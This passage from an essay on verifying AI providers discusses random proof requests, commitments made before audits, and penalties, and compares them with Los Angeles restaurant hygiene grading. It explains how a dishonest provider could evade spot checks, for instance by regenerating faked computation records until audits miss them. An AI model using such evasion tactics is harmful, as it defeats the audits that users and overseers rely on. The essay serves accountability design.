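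If providers have to attach a proof to every answer, they can't single out the people who check, because a user's software can examine the proof without the provider knowing. This is practical for guardrail proofs, which are small and take little compute. For proofs that take a lot of compute, such as FlashProve's, every user's app could instead pick one answer in 10,000 at random and request a proof for it. Someone with 20 answers a day would make a request about every 16 months, and one chip could produce the proofs for a million users. A company other than the provider would have to make the app, because the provider could otherwise rig the selection to skip answers it wanted to hide.

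### Why the request has to come after the answer

In the Telegram demonstration, the user asked for the proof in the same message as the question. A dishonest developer who received such a message could turn the guardrail on for that reply.

The provider therefore has to commit before it knows whether anyone will check. In Guo and colleagues' system, the provider sends a commitment with every answer so that it can't later change its record of how the model produced the text. It keeps the record for a limited time in case somebody asks for a proof. This reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by 1% or less.

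The same rule applies to choosing which parts of a computation to prove. FlashProve can let the provider calculate its own spot checks because it spreads any error across the whole record. Lim and Yong's method doesn't spread errors, so a provider that can calculate which parts it will have to prove can keep altering its fake record until none of the fake parts are selected. Lim and Yong tested this on GPT-2, a small model, with two of 25 parts faked. Proving ten parts should have caught the fraud 65% of the time, but the cheating provider succeeded after three attempts on average and 16 at most, with each attempt taking 12.5 milliseconds.

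In their solution, the provider registers exactly one commitment for each request, and the auditor then supplies a new random number that determines the selection. If the provider could register several commitments and choose among them later, it could cheat as before.

### What has to happen after a failed check

A provider that skips its guardrail on 1% of answers would fail about five of the 500 daily checks in the earlier example. If five different people saw those failures, each would probably take theirs for a glitch, so somebody has to collect the results to spot the pattern.

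They also have to rule out harmless causes of failure. An honest provider whose proofs fail 1% of the time for harmless reasons would also fail about five checks in 500. If that rate were 1 in 10,000, the honest provider would fail about one check every 20 days, and the dishonest provider would stand out clearly.

Auditors don't have to rely on any single failure. Guo and colleagues propose running about 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only if at least four fail. They estimate that an honest provider would have less than a one in ten million chance of rejection on a given day. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of rejection each day, even if the test caught only 1% of bad answers, and would be very unlikely to last a month. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies that overstate how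 many tokens they have used. The auditor keeps sending questions and flags the provider once the accumulated evidence passes a set threshold.

Anyone can confirm a valid proof, but a failed check won't necessarily persuade other people that the provider was dishonest, because a competitor could have damaged a valid file. If the provider has signed a commitment to the answer, a third party can ask it to prove that answer in public. Lim and Yong note that a provider may refuse once it sees which parts it has to prove, so there also need to be consequences for refusing or missing a deadline.

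They express the size of the necessary penalty as

*apF* > *g*

where *g* is what the provider gains by cheating once, *a* is the chance of an audit, *p* is the chance that an audit detects the cheating, and *F* is the penalty. If people check one answer in 10,000 and a check never misses, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times the gain. For a company that saves a tenth of a cent by skipping a filter, that means more than $10 per detected case, which is easy to arrange. A company that earns $100 by steering someone into a bad investment would have to face a penalty of over $1 million. Few customers could impose that, although a reseller might by withdrawing its traffic, as OpenRouter did with Phala.

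### Restaurant grades and the customers who ignored them

Customers can also punish a supplier without checking anything themselves, if someone else publishes inspection results. In late 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within weeks, the county required restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring the kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the scores at the door.

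Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards went up, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

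The 5% gap could arise if one customer in 20 avoided restaurants with a B and the other 19 ignored the card. Jin and Leslie did not measure how many people read the cards. A business with thin profits would have good reason to care about losing a twentieth of its customers.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later disputed the finding about illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the original study's data began. Admissions were already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect. In Orange County, which had no grades, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much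 as in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find that explanation implausible. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually, but the measured drop appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. They trace the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch and attribute its end to changes in egg production.

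The critics have the stronger case on illness. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, but their result also weakens the finding on scores. Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens became cleaner. Without that support, the study is still good evidence that the grades affected where people spent their money, but weaker evidence that restaurants improved.

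*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, provides some evidence of an effect on suppliers. When the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

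### What a similar effect on AI providers would require

Los Angeles County sent inspectors to every restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random times, and reduced the result to a letter grade, so diners did not have to inspect kitchens or interpret a report. For AI, an independent body would have to make the random checks described above on every provider and publish a grade based on how many each one failed. A badge that the provider itself puts under an answer the user has already read would provide neither the independent checks nor the published grade.

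The grade would also have to be compulsory. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to have their grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that the best A restaurants were less likely to disclose than weaker A restaurants. Customers therefore couldn't assume that a restaurant without a grade was dirty. If AI providers could opt out, a missing grade would be just as hard to interpret.

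Reputation alone may not be enough to keep providers honest. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that franchised restaurants tended to free-ride on their chain's good name, and that posted grades improved hygiene even though restaurants already had reputational incentives. A little-known company hosting a famous AI model is in much the same position as a franchise, since customers may choose it for the model's name.

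People would need to see the grade while choosing a service, for example in an app store or a reseller's list of models, and they would need other services to choose from. If a provider with annual revenue of $100 million lost the same 5% because of a poor grade, that would be $5 million a year. This would be enough to make it run a guardrail that cost less than $5 million a year, but not to make it give up cheating that was more profitable.

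Finally, someone would have to test whether better grades led to fewer harmful answers, because a provider could earn an A by running a weak filter every time. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed public inspection data lets outsiders test how well a food safety programme works and explain the results to consumers. The equivalent for AI would be to publish the result of each check and records of the harm that users reported, so that researchers could compare the two before governments and customers came to rely on the grades.
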